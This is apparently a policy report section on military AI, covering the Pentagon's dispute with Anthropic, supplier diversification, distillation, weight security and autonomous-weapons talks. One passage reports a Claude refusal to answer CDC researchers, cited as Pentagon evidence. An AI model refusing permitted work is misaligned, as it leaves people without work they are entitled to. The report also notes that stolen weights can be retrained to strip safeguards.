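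In autumn 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet conduct autonomous warfare reliably. On 24 February 2026, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" but gave the company three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and shut it out of defence work. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

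The two threats rested on opposite assessments, the first that Anthropic was a danger and the second that it was essential. On 27 February, the day before the attack on Iran, Hegseth announced the designation and Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. The government's only written justification was a four-page memorandum, which came after two of the three actions that Anthropic challenged.

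Anthropic sued under two different laws and got opposite results. In August, Judge Rita Lin of the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for criticising it. By then, the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. Lin added that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains that the majority read the second law as requiring only a reasonable concern, not hostile intent. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority wrote that the definition depends "on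 what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

The Pentagon's evidence included Claude's refusal to answer researchers at one agency. This appears to be the incident at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention that Lin's order describes, in which the agency was using the ordinary commercial model instead of the version for national security users. A refusal by one version is weak evidence of how the other would behave. Testing the national security version on realistic military requests would have given the courts much better evidence.

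The case is still open. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear it, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The government opposed the request on 18 November, Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to grant the request because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three reversals are weak evidence without the number of requests that the court refused.

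#### From one supplier to eight

The Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, told reporters in September that relying on a single model had been a mistake, whatever the merits of the dispute. By then the department had signed agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle to put their AI on its classified networks. It announced the agreements on 1 May, after the dispute (DefenseScoop, 2026).

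Some of the eight suppliers mainly sell chips or computing, so counting suppliers overstates the number of independent frontier models. Changing suppliers has not removed every restriction. OpenAI says its Pentagon contracts also forbid using its technology to direct autonomous weapons or conduct mass domestic surveillance, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

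A second supplier is useful in a crisis only if staffs can switch quickly. An unnamed official told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the Pentagon had integrated a version of Google's Gemini within four days of its release. Removing Claude took more than seven months. The department said in early October that it had stopped using Claude, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*. Michael had said in September that all the Maven work had moved to other models months before. But sources told the BBC that staff were still using Claude in operations against Iran a week before the department's statement (*Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, republished by MyJoyOnline).

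The two periods differ so much partly because installing a new model beside an old one is easier than replacing one that other software depends on. A ministry could test replacement by withdrawing a model without warning during an exercise and timing how long the staff takes to regain its earlier output. If that takes 60 days, the spare supplier would not have helped in a 38-day campaign like the one against Iran.

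### Shaping forces

Burdette and colleagues' analysis for RAND points towards buying more cheap uncrewed aircraft and investing more in deception. Governments would make these changes through the defence budget and each service's plans for its future units. Most of the evidence they need concerns narrow AI, because narrow AI flies the aircraft.

Deception is the safer investment. In a hypothetical example, an army has 50 missile launchers, and its enemy has 50 missiles, each of which destroys whatever it hits. The enemy's software flags 90 percent of real launchers, so without decoys the enemy destroys 45 and leaves 5. The army could instead give up five launchers and spend the money on 500 decoys. If the software wrongly flags 10 percent of the decoys, the enemy has about 90 flagged objects but can hit only 50, so about 23 launchers survive. If better AI cuts the false-alarm rate to 1 percent,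 the enemy can hit everything it flags, and four or five launchers survive. Buying decoys therefore saves about 18 more launchers if they work and loses less than one if they fail, so the army can reasonably buy them on weak evidence that they will work, provided they cost as little as assumed here.

Replacing crewed fighters is a much larger gamble. Modest changes to missiles, decoys or time in the fight changed which side won the battle between 950 cheap aircraft and 300 better ones. An air force that retires its fighters and turns out to be wrong might need a decade to rebuild its squadrons. Before retiring them, it should want to see large groups of uncrewed aircraft succeed against an opposing team that jams them and changes its tactics.

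In the meantime, the air force could buy one squadron of uncrewed aircraft and pay a factory to reserve space for a second production line. If the aircraft perform poorly, the air force loses what it spent on the squadron and the factory space. If they perform well, it already has trained crews and can expand production sooner.

### Access to models and chips

#### What a lead of several months is worth

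Estimates of the American lead over China vary. The Cipher Brief cites a lead of three to seven months over open Chinese models. *Pariul riscant al Anthropic în plină cursă globală pentru inteligența artificială* (Dima, 2026) reported in December that Anthropic puts its own lead over the big Chinese developers at six to 12 months. Anthropic has an interest in how large its lead looks, but its estimate may also differ because it covers only its own models rather than the whole American industry.

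*The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away* (Elbaum, 2026) cites Stanford AI Index figures showing that the gap on Arena, a leaderboard based on which answers people prefer, fell from 17 percent in 2023 to 2.7 percent. Arena scores can hide large differences on difficult work. In Anthropic's simulated drone tests, for example, Opus 5 did far better than Kimi K3.

Armed forces take years to absorb AI, but a lead in models can persist through that delay. Suppose an American model comes out in January 2027 and a Chinese equivalent seven months later, in August. If both armies need 24 months to absorb them, the American army is ready in January 2029 and the Chinese army in August 2029, still seven months apart. Slow absorption therefore does not quite support the Cipher Brief's conclusion that such a lead is effectively meaningless for armed forces.

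A lead can disappear if the follower absorbs the technology faster. If China's army needs only 16 months, it is ready in December 2028, a month before the American army. An eight-month difference between two armies would be unsurprising when absorption takes years. The argument that a short lead is fragile is therefore correct, and it implies that cutting seven months from American adoption would help as much as doubling the lead.

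A lead could be worth more for uses that avoid this delay. AI developers can use a new model in their own research the day they finish it, and if that research speeds up enough, a small lead could compound into a very large one. A few specialists could also use a new model immediately to find flaws in an enemy's radar software, while a division's planning staff would need longer to change its habits. Early access is therefore most valuable where a small team can act alone and a single success matters.

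A trial could measure the value of the American lead by giving some staffs the newest American model and others the best model a rival can obtain. In a hypothetical result, staffs produce workable plans 50 percent of the time with their usual tools, 64 percent with the rival's model and 68 percent with the newest. The lead accounts for only 4 of the 18 points of improvement, so denying the rival the newest model would do little to hinder its planning. If the rival's model reached only 53 percent, the lead would account for 15 of the 18 points, and the case for restrictions would be strong.

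#### Distillation

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The student's developer sends the teacher many questions, collects the answers and any visible reasoning, discards the bad answers, and trains the student to imitate the rest. The developer doesn't need access to the teacher's files. Elbaum reports that Anthropic accused DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, of sending Claude millions of requests through thousands of fraudulent accounts.

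Elbaum illustrates the savings from distillation with a misleading comparison. He says researchers in a 2023 Stanford project distilled Meta's Llama into a student for $600, compared with $82,000 to train Llama. But Llama was the student, and the teacher was an OpenAI model. The $600 paid for extra training on top of an $82,000 model, so the project showed that distillation can cheaply improve an existing model.

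Elbaum thinks it highly likely that distillation explains a significant part of China's progress, though he concedes that its exact contribution would be hard to measure. He argues that Chinese developers lack the computing power to discover the same abilities by trial and error. He puts the US share of the world's high-end AI computing power at roughly three-quarters and China's at 15 percent.

The US government has restricted exports of advanced chips since 2022. These controls cannot stop a developer from training a model on another model's answers, but they can limit how large a model the developer can train and how many copies an army can run. The policy has been inconsistent. By mid-2026, the Commerce Department had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy Nvidia's H200 chips, but The Cipher Brief reported that none had arrived because Beijing was steering buyers towards Chinese chipmakers.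 If Chinese companies would avoid the chips anyway, a ban costs Nvidia fewer sales but also achieves less.

Developers can counter distillation by checking who opens accounts and blocking suspicious patterns of requests. A bill before Congress, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, would create a legal framework for responding to it. Mistakes in identifying distillation would harm legitimate customers, since a company testing Claude's answers at scale can look much like one copying them. The federal review of new models exempts open ones, including Chinese models, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. Restrictions on American products alone would therefore do little to stop an armed group that can download an open model nearly as good.

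#### Exclusive early access for the military

Elbaum wants the Pentagon to station liaisons inside AI companies. When the liaisons see a major advance coming, the government would negotiate a period in which only the US military could use the new model. The National Security Council would authorise the delay in public release, and an "overmatch premium" would compensate the developer for lost sales. He cites Executive Order 14409's voluntary 30-day access as a precedent, although that order is about security and does not aim to withhold a model from the public for military advantage.

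An exclusive period lengthens the lead because a rival starts distilling a model two months later than it otherwise would if the military receives it two months before the public. Elbaum adds that developers release new models every four to six months, so American forces would have the next one by the time a rival had copied the last. This holds only if the Pentagon can adopt a new model about twice a year. Otherwise it would pay for exclusive access to models its staffs had not yet learned to use.

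Delaying releases could be expensive. If each new model brought its developer an extra $1 billion a month (an invented figure), delaying two or three releases a year by two months each would cost the developer $4 billion to $6 billion a year. American hospitals and power companies would also wait longer for a model that could help them repair their software, and developers outside the scheme could take the delayed company's customers.

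The liaisons are the most convincing part of the proposal. They would cost little, and evaluators who knew about upcoming models could prepare tests and recruit officers months in advance. Exclusive access makes more sense as a rare exception, for a model that has already shown a large uplift on a task that a small team can perform immediately. Elbaum's other recommendations, such as training models on fresh data from the theatre of war and automatically blocking updates that make a model lose earlier abilities, would be useful even without a head start.

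### Protecting model weights

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. A thief who copies them gets the original model, while distillation produces an imitation. The thief can also retrain the model to remove its safeguards.

The value of protecting a model's weights depends on how far behind rivals are. If they are seven months behind, stealing the weights on release day saves them about seven months of work, while stealing them six months later saves about one. Security should therefore be tightest for unreleased and very recent models. An assessment would justify the expense if it found that a new model gives military staffs a large uplift that they do not get from any model a rival can download or distil.

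Developers' own security is the main protection against model theft, and governments can strengthen it through contracts and by sharing intelligence about attackers. Nevo and colleagues' *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a RAND study, defines five levels of security, the highest of which should withstand the most capable states. The bill from Banks and Gillibrand would require large suppliers to report a theft within 72 hours, which would help the Pentagon respond but would not recover the stolen model.

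Strict protection of a model's weights limits its military use. The Cipher Brief reports that OpenAI's Pentagon contract provides its models only through the cloud, so nobody can build them into equipment that troops carry. An enemy who captures a vehicle then finds no weights inside, but the crew loses the model whenever the link fails. A ministry could give forward units an older, smaller model whose capture it could tolerate, and run a field trial to measure how much uplift those units give up.

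### International agreements

Governments have two main forums for rules on military AI. The narrower one, the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, already restricts mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its members have discussed autonomous weapons for over a decade. News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) describes these as weapons that can select and engage targets without human intervention.

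In September 2026, a group of government experts agreed on elements of a possible agreement on autonomous weapons. Campaigners then asked for a one-year mandate to negotiate a binding protocol, according to Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026). The convention's review conference, which ended in Geneva on 21 November, instead gave experts two more years to develop an agreement and recommend whether it should be binding, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

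More than 100 states wanted a treaty, but the convention decides by consensus. Russia obstructed tighter limits and the United States did not support binding rules, according to the Ukrainian site LB.ua, citing The Guardian. In October, 163 states had backed negotiations in a UN General Assembly committee, where a majority is enough. The Assembly could start a separate process, but a treaty without the main military powers would restrain few of the forces most likely to build such weapons.

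The broader forum is REAIM, a series of summits on responsible AI in the military domain. It also covers decision support, but its declarations are not binding. About 60 countries, including the United States but not China, endorsed its 2024 document in Seoul. At the next summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries attending endorsed the declaration, and the United States and China did not.

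The effects most likely to come from frontier AI fall largely outside the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons. Prompt Media's *ONU discută reglementarea armelor autonome bazate pe inteligență artificială* (2026) points out that Israel's Lavender and Gospel systems, which help to identify targets in Gaza, do not automatically count as autonomous weapons. A model that drafts fuel plans is even further from meeting the definition of an autonomous weapon.

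Such uses are also hard to limit. Inspectors can count missiles and examine whether a drone can attack without an operator, but a planning model runs in a data centre, and the same program may write both attack orders and payroll letters. An army could delete it before an inspection and reinstall it the next day. Each gain may also be too small to attract attention. Few governments would negotiate over a 5 percent improvement in truck repairs, yet if AI improved ten functions by 5 percent each and the gains multiplied, which is the most favourable case, the force would be about 63 percent more effective.

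Rules on conduct are more practical than limits on the software. Two governments could agree that a named person must approve each strike after seeing the date of the intelligence behind it. Verification would still be difficult, because each government would have to show its opponent the records of real attacks. They may find it easier to agree on keeping models away from armed groups, since both would benefit. In May 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced a planned US-Chinese protocol with that aim, according to The Cipher Brief. Evidence that models greatly increase what novices can do would strengthen the case for it.

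### What secrecy costs each decision

An enemy could learn from a published assessment which decoys fool American software, or an armed group could learn which model is most useful to it. Secrecy also lets officers report failures frankly. These are good reasons to keep detailed scores and test questions secret, especially while a weakness remains.

Secrecy causes different problems for different decisions. Congress can read classified reports when it votes on a budget, but only if the Pentagon has collected the evidence and shares it. The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, says that officials often hide even basic information about whether military AI is effective and safe, and questions whether suppliers give the Pentagon the data it needs to check. Restrictions on chips and models depend on cooperation from companies and allies, who are more likely to accept lost sales if they can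 see some of the evidence.

Sharing test material with developers carries a separate risk. The Pentagon's agreements with four AI companies let the companies receive benchmark datasets for military uses and briefings on missions and threats, according to The Intercept (2026). This could help developers fix real problems. But if they train on the questions, later scores will overstate what their models can do, so the Pentagon should keep a second set of questions that no developer sees.

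Secrecy does the most harm in negotiations, because a government cannot persuade a rival that a practice endangers both of them while hiding all the evidence. But Caroline Zier, who leads OpenAI's national security initiatives, advises American negotiators to weigh what they share with China against what they can expect to learn. Negotiators could begin by sharing evidence about failures that reveal little about either side's strengths, such as how often staffs approve a target that software recommended from an outdated database entry.
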